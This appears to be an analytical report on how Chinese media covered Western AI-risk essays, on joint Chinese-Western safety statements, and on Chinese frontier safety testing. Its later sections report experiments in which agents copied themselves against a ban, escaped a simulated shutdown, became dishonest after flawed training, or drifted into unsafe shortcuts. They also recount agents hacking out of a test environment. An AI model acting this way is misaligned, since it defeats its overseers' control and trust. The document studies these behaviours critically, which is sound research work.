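Major technology and financial outlets covered all four texts, but Duff found very little coverage from state-affiliated bodies. The Paper, which he classes as state media, carried pieces on AI 2027 and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Paper's piece on AI 2027 was the New Intelligence Era article, so even that is weak evidence of what the state thought of the scenario.

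### How often China came up

Duff gives separate shares for only two of the essays, AI 2027 and Amodei's, but his totals imply a combined share of roughly half for Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Those two account for 13 and 6 of the 61 articles, which leaves 42 for AI 2027 and Amodei's essay. A split of 20 and 22 fits the percentages best, since 12 of 20 is 60% and 4 of 22 is 18%. The overall share of 43% is about 26 articles, and subtracting those 12 and 4 leaves about 10 of the remaining 19.

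This estimate is rough because Duff rounds his percentages and puts both of the larger groups at "over 20", which doesn't quite fit a group of exactly 20. Splitting the 42 evenly still leaves about 10 of 19. The figures for those 19 aren't broken down by essay, so between 4 and 10 of the 13 articles on *Situational Awareness* mentioned competition, depending on how many of the six on *Superintelligence Strategy* did.

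Coverage of Amodei's essay lowers the overall figure considerably, to 43%. Among articles on the other three texts, about 22 of 39 (56%) mentioned US–China competition. That is still low for texts about rivalry between states, and Duff adds that the mentions were almost always in passing.

Amodei's essay may have scored so much lower partly because a writer can summarise it fairly without mentioning China. Duff calls US–China competition a central theme of all four texts, but Amodei discusses five dangers: AI systems with hostile aims, terrorists who use AI for mass destruction, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. China appears mainly in the discussion of seizing power, and a journalist with 800 words might well choose to write about job losses instead. In AI 2027, by contrast, the race with China is central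 to the plot.

Duff did not compare these shares with Western coverage, so it is unclear how far 18% falls below what an uncensored press would produce. A summary of Amodei's essay by Semafor, an American news site, mentioned export controls on chips for China in only a few sentences, so even a short text has room for the point. But one summary is not enough for a comparison, which would require applying Duff's categories to a similar mix of American or European technology sites.

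### Why the audience for AI 2027 looked larger

jeanne_ and eeeee judged the audience for AI 2027 to be small, while Duff puts it at likely over a million. Most of the difference comes from what each study could count. The earlier one stopped after the first days and had no readership figures for the New Intelligence Era article. Duff looked back after about a year, found more than 20 sources and included WeChat accounts with millions of followers, whose articles other sites regularly republish.

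The two accounts differ less in their Zhihu figures than in their verdicts. Duff found nearly 200,000 views for Zhihu threads on the scenario, and jeanne_ and eeeee had recorded roughly 155,000 within days, so more than three-quarters of the views came almost at once. One or two places already had a large audience early on, but the many posts with very few views made the coverage as a whole look unsuccessful.

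Duff's larger estimate is plausible. Most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more, so some 20 articles averaging 50,000 views would total a million. But views overstate the number of readers, because someone who opened a Zhihu thread, a WeChat article and a copy of it on Sina Finance would count three times, and a view may last only a few seconds. The coverage probably reached a large part of the Chinese public that follows AI closely, but a very small part of the public as a whole.

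Amodei's essay attracted at least as much interest. Zhihu threads about it received nearly 280,000 views. New Intelligence Era, which had produced the abridged timeline of AI 2027, summarised the essay a day after publication. It compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles over humanity, and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", even though he campaigns for American controls on chip exports to China.

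### From "CCP" to "large state entities"

The mildest softening Duff describes is making a specific claim more general. An account called 硅星GenAI summarised Amodei's warning about the use of AI to seize power, but left out that he had the Chinese government in mind. A headhunting firm went further in its translation and replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". This substitution is more revealing than an omission in a summary, which could have been made to save space, because the translator understood the term and chose a safer one.

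Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large provider of financial news, published the most complete Chinese version, a nearly full translation. Duff reports that it omitted only the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat. An English version of the same article, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), suggests that the cuts went further. The English was evidently translated back from Chinese, because the title of Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* appears as "Merciful Machines" in one place and "The Compassionate Machine" in another. The table compares this version with the original chapter on seizing power.

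| Point in Amodei's chapter | English version of the Wallstreetcn article |
|---|---|
| The CCP comes first among the actors he fears | Missing |
| AI surveillance could find and crush dissent on a scale unseen "even with the CCP" | Missing |
| TikTok may spread CCP propaganda to children | Missing |
| The United States should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the CCP | Missing, though chips remain the "biggest bottleneck" |
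| China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity | Kept |
| Autonomous weapons could help to defend Taiwan | Kept |
| Democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within | Kept |
| People may no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists | Kept |

The cuts removed every sentence in the chapter that names the CCP but left several arguments that the Party would surely dislike more than a remark about TikTok. Whoever made them seems to have been avoiding the Party's name rather than critical ideas. An attentive reader could still tell that Amodei wants to deprive China of chips, because the remaining text discusses China's lag in chip production and argues against giving "their AI industry" a boost.

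The cuts also left references to missing text. The English version refers to three methods of seizing power described above, though only two remain, and it contains an objection to "this sale" of chips, though no sale has been mentioned. One cut changes Amodei's meaning. He lists the actors he fears in order of severity, with the CCP first and democracies that compete in AI second. Wallstreetcn's version omits the CCP entry, so a reader would conclude that Amodei considers the democracies the greatest danger.

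It is unclear who made the cuts. A translator, an editor or a Chinese AI model used for the translation could have made the original cut. Duff read the Chinese text, and whoever prepared the English version could have removed more. A few smaller omissions, such as a clause about the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, look like carelessness, but that doesn't explain why the CCP's name was removed everywhere it appeared in the chapter.

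Duff thinks individual contributors and editors most likely made the omissions in his sample without state instructions. He argues that the originals are freely accessible in China and that some Chinese sources openly discuss the passages on China. The second argument is stronger, since a general order to omit those passages would have left fewer sources discussing them. Free access to the originals proves little about what Chinese outlets may publish.

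He also suggests that editors cut geopolitics because their readers prefer news about technology. This could explain many of the short summaries, but it is a poor explanation for a translation of about 19,000 words, whose readers had chosen to read the whole argument. The Wallstreetcn and headhunter versions are therefore the study's best evidence of self-censorship, though they are only two of its 61 sources.

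Chinese media had less to soften when an American warning did not cast China as the enemy. In April 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with two leading Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Duff found a prominent commentary on the panel, which several Chinese sites carried. It stressed Sanders's fears and his proposals for a treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements.

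### Neutral tone

Duff classes 85% of the 61 sources (about 52) as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's content; the other nine did. He describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". A neutral classification doesn't show sympathy, so the evidence for it comes from individual examples, such as the portrait of Amodei and a Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while their car goes over a cliff.

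Neutral framing describes an article's tone, not whether the journalist believed the forecast. A journalist may retell one without comment because it seems plausible, because a rival outlet has already published it, or because taking a position on an American view of China would be risky. Readers' opinions may also differ from the coverage, and Duff did not survey them. In the same week that New Intelligence Era retold AI 2027 without objection, many users in a Zhihu thread attacked the scenario as biased against China.

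The omissions probably also made the tone more neutral. Had Chinese outlets kept passages such as the one calling the Party the most likely source of an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare", some would have felt obliged to rebut them, and the share of neutral articles might have been lower. The 85% figure therefore partly reflects the reception of milder essays than the Americans wrote.

Based on his study, Duff expects that participants in official or unofficial talks between the two countries can assume familiarity with Western ideas about very advanced AI and move quickly to practical measures. That seems reasonable for the danger of losing control of AI, which Chinese outlets reported at length, but less so for the essays' politics. Someone who knows the essays only from softened versions may not realise that some writers who warn about loss of control also want to keep China behind. However,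 the scientists and former officials who attend such talks can usually read the originals, and often know the arguments from meetings abroad.

### How foreign ideas reach Chinese rules

Duff suggests that the writers and readers of outlets such as New Intelligence Era and Synced may influence policymakers and key employees of Chinese AI companies. To explain how, he relies on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) introduced a model of Chinese AI policy as a four-layer funnel, and a second paper applied the model to two regulations.

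Real events and conditions sit at the top of the funnel and create a need for policy. President Xi's worldview and Party ideology then shape how officials understand the problem. In what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over proposals, and companies lobby against those they dislike. Finally, ministries and Party bodies draft the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between these layers, and Xi does not appear to help write particular AI regulations.

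*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows how much a single text can influence regulation under the right conditions. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, building on research by Chinese sociologists, described how algorithms set routes and delivery times that exploited and endangered food couriers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to their planned rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules had started from the Party's worry about who decides what news people see. Companies had a smaller influence on the rules on AI-generated media, persuading regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis".

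In both debates, Chinese academics, journalists, companies and even state media studied American examples, such as New York City's requirements for transparent algorithms and deepfake videos by BuzzFeed News, and adapted what they found useful. Sheehan considers this a real channel for American influence. That influence was limited, though, because in both of his cases the original impulse came from the Party's concern about online content, and foreign ideas helped Chinese actors who already had a problem to solve.

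Sheehan's method also provides a test for Duff's claim. He starts from a finished regulation, breaks it down into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one backwards. The term "algorithmic recommendation" is unusual enough for him to find when state media first used it and what they were worried about. To credit one of the four essays with a Chinese rule, a researcher would need to find something distinctive in the rule, such as an unusual term or requirement, that also appears in the essay. They would also need to trace a route between the two, such as a paper by a government adviser that cites the essay and predates the rule's first draft, and rule out other sources for the same idea.

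General worries about AI do not meet this test, because Gao Wen and the science ministry's experts had voiced them in China by 2021, years before the essays. An official who calls for human control of AI in 2026 could have taken the idea from them, from the Bletchley Declaration or from a colleague. A Chinese proposal for mutual deterrence against superintelligence projects would be a better candidate, because that idea is much more closely associated with *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff does not trace any of the four essays to a rule, an official's speech or a company's decision.

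Sheehan's account may also fit the dangers of advanced AI less well than it fits the regulations he studied. Those regulations came mainly from the Cyberspace Administration and concerned apps that hundreds of millions of people already used. Food couriers could describe their injuries to reporters, whose readers ordered from the companies responsible. Superintelligence has no victims yet to cause a similar outcry, and the bodies that would handle it include security agencies, whose deliberations are much less open to academics and journalists.

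Duff's more modest claim is easier to defend. He writes that wide discussion of the limits of human control makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced systems without having heard of the danger. Engineers at Chinese AI companies are an obvious audience for Synced and New Intelligence Era, and some have very likely read these articles. To show that the articles affected their work, a researcher could interview them or look for the essays' arguments in their companies' safety policies and technical papers.

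## Joint statements and reports by Chinese and Western scientists

Some Chinese scientists have signed or helped to write international warnings about AI. A few of them appear repeatedly, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Two others are Zhang Ya-Qin, a colleague of Yao and Xue at Tsinghua University and a former president of the internet company Baidu, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table shows each man's role in the main documents, with a blank where none is confirmed.

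| Document | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Zeng | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | | Signed | | Signed | |
| Ditchley dialogue, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | | Signed | |
| Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
| Paper in *Science*, May 2024 | Co-author | Co-author | Co-author | | |
| Venice dialogue, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
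| Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | Signed | | Signed | | Attended |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | | China's nominee | |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Steering committee | Steering committee | Steering committee | | Steering committee |

### The Beijing red lines

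The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is the shortest of these texts. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy to sign because it doesn't propose how to reduce the risk, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced more specific proposals. Yao and Zhang convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The participants met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit and called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

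At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them as follows:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
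3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

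The first line permits recursive self-improvement as long as people approve and help, so OpenBrain in *AI 2027* could automate most of its research without crossing it. Agent-4 would cross the fifth line by hiding its aims, but that line is the hardest to enforce, since a model that consistently deceives its testers will pass their tests.

The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems do not cross the red lines. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

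At least a dozen of the signatories came from mainland China, according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website. They included the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Signing did not commit their companies to the spending target. The scientists also presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers.

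Two months later, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It repeated the demand for a third of research budgets and argued that governments should be ready to halt development of a model with dangerous abilities.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

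At the Venice dialogue in September 2024, the participants called AI safety a "global public good". They wanted national safety authorities to agree on how to register models, report incidents and prepare for emergencies. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which carries the statement, adds that developers should have to show these authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing dialogue. The participants also called for research on verification, so that countries could check each other's claims about their AI.

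*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) summarises the scientists' view that highly capable AI would probably arrive in the coming decades but could be imminent. That range is wide enough that both the people who proposed the dates in *AI 2027* and those who found them absurd could agree with it.

The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 dealt mainly with deception by AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had described the dangers as largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. They called for red lines that outsiders can verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research on AI that is safe by design.

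Besides Yao and Xue, the signatories included Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun; and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. That essay proposes that states deter one another, while the Shanghai statement proposes that they agree on limits. Under either approach, each state needs a way to find out what the other is doing.

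A fifth dialogue followed in London in 2026. Tsinghua experts signed its declaration on the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### A conditional ban

The October 2025 statement went further than the dialogues, which had tried to limit what AI systems do. It demands a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which does not explain who would measure either condition or enforce the ban.

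Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang among the signatories, and Zeng later said he and Xue had also signed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also lists an AI executive called Peng Zhang, probably the head of Zhipu AI who had signed in Beijing. By signing, the Chinese scientists supported going well beyond their country's rules, which at the time dealt mainly with present harms.

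### Reports without signatures

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises research and recommends no policies. It leaves open whether progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, for instance because AI speeds up AI research. Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Zeng was China's nominee to the advisory panel, according to the British government's list of members. The panel gave only technical feedback, so his membership doesn't commit him or Beijing to the report's findings.

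The United States had a representative on that list in July 2025 but is not among the countries named in the finished report. That made China's participation worth advertising, and Xu (2026) advertised it in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*. The article names China as a supporter of the report and describes the country's safety framework and company pledges. It also repeats a warning, awkward for Chinese developers, that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) after its release.

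Fu Ying had been less respectful of the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. On a panel with Bengio at the Paris summit in February 2025, she thanked him for the "very, very long" report, which ran to more than 400 pages in Chinese, and said she had not finished it, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. She and Bengio both signed the Shanghai statement five months later.

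*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two people from CAICT, all taking part as individuals. One priority is to design tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Another is to check the oversight of AI systems, since developers increasingly use AI to do it. Rivals can agree on such an agenda more easily than on a ban, because shared safety research does little to weaken their competitive positions.

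### The Sanders panel

Senator Bernie Sanders held his panel on existential risk at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Xue and Zeng joined online, along with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who criticised the invitation to the Chinese scientists. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

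In a transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders asked whether Hinton exaggerates when he gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Zeng gave no number, but replied that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical method for doing so. He thought a catastrophe could come sooner, because people wrongly believe current AI understands them and may trust it with decisions.

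Zeng then openly disagreed with Krueger, who had suggested that a superintelligence might treat humans the way humans treat weaker species. Zeng argued that if people learn to treat animals better, they can teach AI to be "super altruistic" and live with it in a "symbiotic society". He called AI a mirror of humanity. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, so he concluded that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data.

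That conclusion doesn't follow from the 94 matches. A person and a machine may both deceive because deception helps them reach a goal, even if neither learned it from the other. This matters for Zeng's hopes, because better human examples would help much less against a system that deceives for this reason.

He also told Sanders that 100% safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their theorems rule out a general method that could decide for every possible program whether it is safe. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular program if they design it with such proofs in mind, but for AI they would first have to define "safe" precisely. The Beijing statement, which Zeng signed, lists mathematical proofs as one way for developers to show that their systems respect the red lines.

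Xue spoke mostly about governments. He said international efforts are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and geopolitics divides the major AI countries. When asked what China does about the risks, he described quick, provisional regulation that avoids heavy punishment where there is no clear danger to the public. His examples were data protection laws, rules for generative AI and companies' voluntary pledges. None of them was written mainly to prevent loss of control, and Xue conceded that the system has weaknesses.

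Xue also rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He said companies from other countries may overtake both, so the real contest is a global one to build the best safe and reliable models. This answers the charge that China is the enemy, but it doesn't solve the problem in *AI 2027* that a close rival of any nationality discourages a pause. More rivals would make a pause harder. Independently of this argument, Xue proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries would work together on safety standards, technology and emergency protocols.

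Tsinghua I-AIIG's own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), stresses that the four speakers agreed and leaves out Zeng's dispute with Krueger. The institute, which Xue heads, also published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). There he calls AI a change people must learn to "embrace", whereas Pekingnology's transcript has him saying "cope with". The institute may have used his prepared notes.

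### Yao, Zhou and the Shanghai forum

Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that humanity could be eliminated. He has since divided the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", presumably meaning the loss of people's mental skills. Tsinghua I-AIIG reports that he also rejected isolation as a route to safety and asked for open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests.

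Zhou's approach is closer to engineering. His "45-degree law" requires safety to improve in step with capability, and in July 2025 he proposed five levels of AGI with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, where AI exceeds 99% of human experts in many fields, he wants systems to be able to reflect on their own behaviour. His laboratory turned part of this programme into a risk management framework. Zhou's law would let developers keep building stronger AI as long as safety keeps up, while the superintelligence statement would stop them short of superintelligence until the public and scientists agree to go further.

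Zhou and Xue both spoke at the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, which Concordia AI held during the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. President Xi gave the conference's keynote speech. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, other speakers at the forum included Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, and the topics were open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. The 2024 forum covered the broader topics of safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation.

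Open weights are a delicate subject in Shanghai because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed ones by 3 to 12 months. If a closed model crosses the Beijing red line on weapons, an open one may therefore do so within a year, and users could remove its safeguards. Casper and Mindermann recommend that developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and test each model before release by trying to retrain it for harmful uses. Zhou, Xue and Bengio sat on the steering committee of that report, which came out the same month as the forum.

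Zheng Nanning, a former university president, had already raised recursive self-improvement at the 2025 conference, warning that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". By 2026 more immediate dangers were also attracting attention. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

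### Whom the signatories speak for

A sceptic can object that these are a handful of well-travelled scientists, three of them from one university, whom the organisers invited because they were likely to agree. Nobody from DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, is on the organisers' list for the dialogues or among the contributors in Singapore. Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, reported that the United Nations named 40 candidates for its own scientific panel on AI in February 2026, including two from China. Those two, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, are outside this group.

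The official posts held by the group's members count against the objection. Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which called for human control of AI in 2021, and Zeng is a member. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng also leads a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Xue advises the committee, which is preparing a report on frontier AI risk (World Internet Conference, 2026).

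Their institutions have varying degrees of state backing. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had said this publicly before. Tsinghua, Zhou's laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are members, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that Zeng's institute is not. Also in July, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, though the official account doesn't specify which risks they discussed.

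These posts and meetings show that the signatories can reach senior officials, but not that the officials agree with them. They also don't show how many other Chinese researchers share the signatories' fears. Zheng's warning is useful evidence on both points, though from only one person, because he had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier and had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before.

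Some American critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same posts. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* lists the government ties of Xue and Zeng as grounds for suspicion. Chinese interests could explain some signatures, since a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 would have hurt the leading American companies most. But they don't explain as well why executives of Zhipu AI and Stepfun signed calls for red lines that would also bind their own companies.

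## Chinese safety research and the academic dispute over AGI risk

In March 2024, scientists agreed in Beijing on red lines that no AI system should cross, but these don't help a developer judge how close a model is to crossing them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that adds an earlier warning line. The laboratory has since tested about 30 models for the risks the framework covers.

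### Yellow and red lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sets red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which mark concrete scenarios that could lead to them. It draws both according to where people use a model, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make the harm possible. For biological weapons, the threat might be a terrorist with access to a public chatbot, and one enabling ability is finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol. The researchers then test models for such abilities and check whether the models refuse to give dangerous information.

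The results place a model in one of three zones for each risk. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen. The laboratory cannot force other developers to follow these rules.

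The framework is based on the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou Bowen proposed with three co-authors in 2024. The name refers to a graph of capability and safety, on which the two should rise together along the 45-degree line. The law is a standard that developers can fail to meet. Shanghai AI Lab found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newer models, which puts them below the line.

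The angle is also hard to take literally because capability and safety have no common unit, so rescaling one axis changes the slope without changing the model. The yellow and red lines are more useful in practice because they tie particular abilities to particular precautions.

### Test results

The 2025 report covered 18 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An updated edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added experiments in five of the seven risk areas and a newer set of 13 models.

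| Risk | Zones of the 18 models, July 2025 | New findings, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green | Limited success in 32 test environments |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most | – |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models persuade better |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data causes dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
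| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents that store memories and tools can drift into unsafe behaviour |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | 7 of 21 model versions escaped a simulated shutdown at least once |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone | – |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Collusion has no zone because its danger depends on both what each AI can do and the social system in which several AIs operate.

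No model crossed a red line in 2025, but some of the green results are less reassuring than they look. For "uncontrolled AI research", the laboratory tested whether models pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Such deception is a serious danger, but the test doesn't measure how well a model can do AI research. A model could pass and still be able to speed up the development of its successors.

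Liu and colleagues' finding on cyberattacks quickly became dated. They stopped testing at the end of January 2026 and concluded that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks was still low. Colville recounts in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that later in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a secure test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Liu and colleagues had warned that their tests might not show everything a determined attacker could get from a model.

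The new edition also proposes countermeasures. One training method reduced opinion shifts by 62% in a small Alibaba model and by 49% in a larger one. The method makes models harder to persuade, but most models were in the yellow zone because they can influence people, and a model that resists manipulation by other AIs may still manipulate its users.

The experiments on deception are more worrying. Liu and colleagues trained models on flawed answers in a narrow field and found that they became dishonest in unrelated ones. Flawed answers making up 1 to 5% of the training data were enough to cause this. Feedback from biased users had a similar effect, even though nobody intended to teach the models to lie. Removing bad examples helped only partly.

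Agents can also change after release. When an agent saves its experiences and reuses tools it has made, it may learn that an unsafe shortcut earns a high score. Liu and colleagues call this "misevolution" and found that reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

Contrary to expectations, agents that rewrote their own instructions after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became harder to attack. This is probably because 38% of the most popular posts dealt with safety or attacks. The experiment covered only a few open models and one kind of stored file, so it doesn't show that agents generally learn good habits from one another.

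### Copying under threat of shutdown

The self-replication tests come closest to the popular idea of an AI that escapes. In the 2025 version, each agent had to keep an overloaded service running. Nobody told the agents to copy themselves, but many did, and some started far too many copies. Other highly capable models stayed within their limits. In some cases, a threat of shutdown led agents to try copying themselves again despite a ban.

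In the 2026 version, an automated process kept removing copies of the agent, including any new ones started in the same place. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process did not affect. The table gives results for five of the 21 model versions, all from the 2025 list.

| Model | Started at least one copy | Set up a separate service | Exceeded three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
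| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Liu and colleagues describe the successful runs as "self-preservation". That goes too far, because the instructions told the agent that its main task was to keep its service available and that it must act if copies disappeared. An agent that set up a separate service was following its instructions, and Liu and colleagues count this step as completing the task. The agent used an ordinary command that starts another copy from a stored image, so it did not have to steal its own weights or break into a new machine.

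The excess copies are better evidence of danger because the task did not require them. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made too many copies and still failed in most runs. The agents that ignored a ban in the earlier experiment are even stronger evidence, because they acted against an instruction.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops the InternLM family of models, but neither edition lists an InternLM model among those tested. The reports are therefore useful as outside checks on other developers, but they don't show whether the laboratory meets its own standard.

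### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models over time and gives them a Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, published with the platform's first results, reports that the highest index of any model had risen within a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

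OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models scored consistently low on the index, although they were among the most capable, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as capabilities. The increases are for the riskiest models and don't show that the average model became more dangerous. But the riskiest model may matter most for misuse, since a criminal can choose which one to use.

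Concordia AI reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July, and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that "multiple models" had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from changes to the tests in version 2.0, so comparing it directly with the first version's percentages is risky.

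The American research firm SemiAnalysis found that China's latest AI safety framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Crossing a threshold therefore has no automatic consequences, and a developer whose model scores badly may be embarrassed but will not be ordered to stop.

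Concordia's platform is more independent than a company's own tests, but Concordia also co-wrote the Shanghai laboratory's framework. Agreement between the platform and the framework is therefore not independent confirmation of their approach, since both could omit the same danger.

### The number and subjects of papers

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. By mid-2026, Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 papers a month, up from a couple in 2023, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a two-week visit. The monthly figure was nearly 15 in spring 2024.

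Growth of this size is hard to explain if Chinese scientists regard frontier safety as a foreign trend, although the number of papers is weak evidence of their quality and AI research as a whole has also expanded. The Shanghai laboratory alone accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database.

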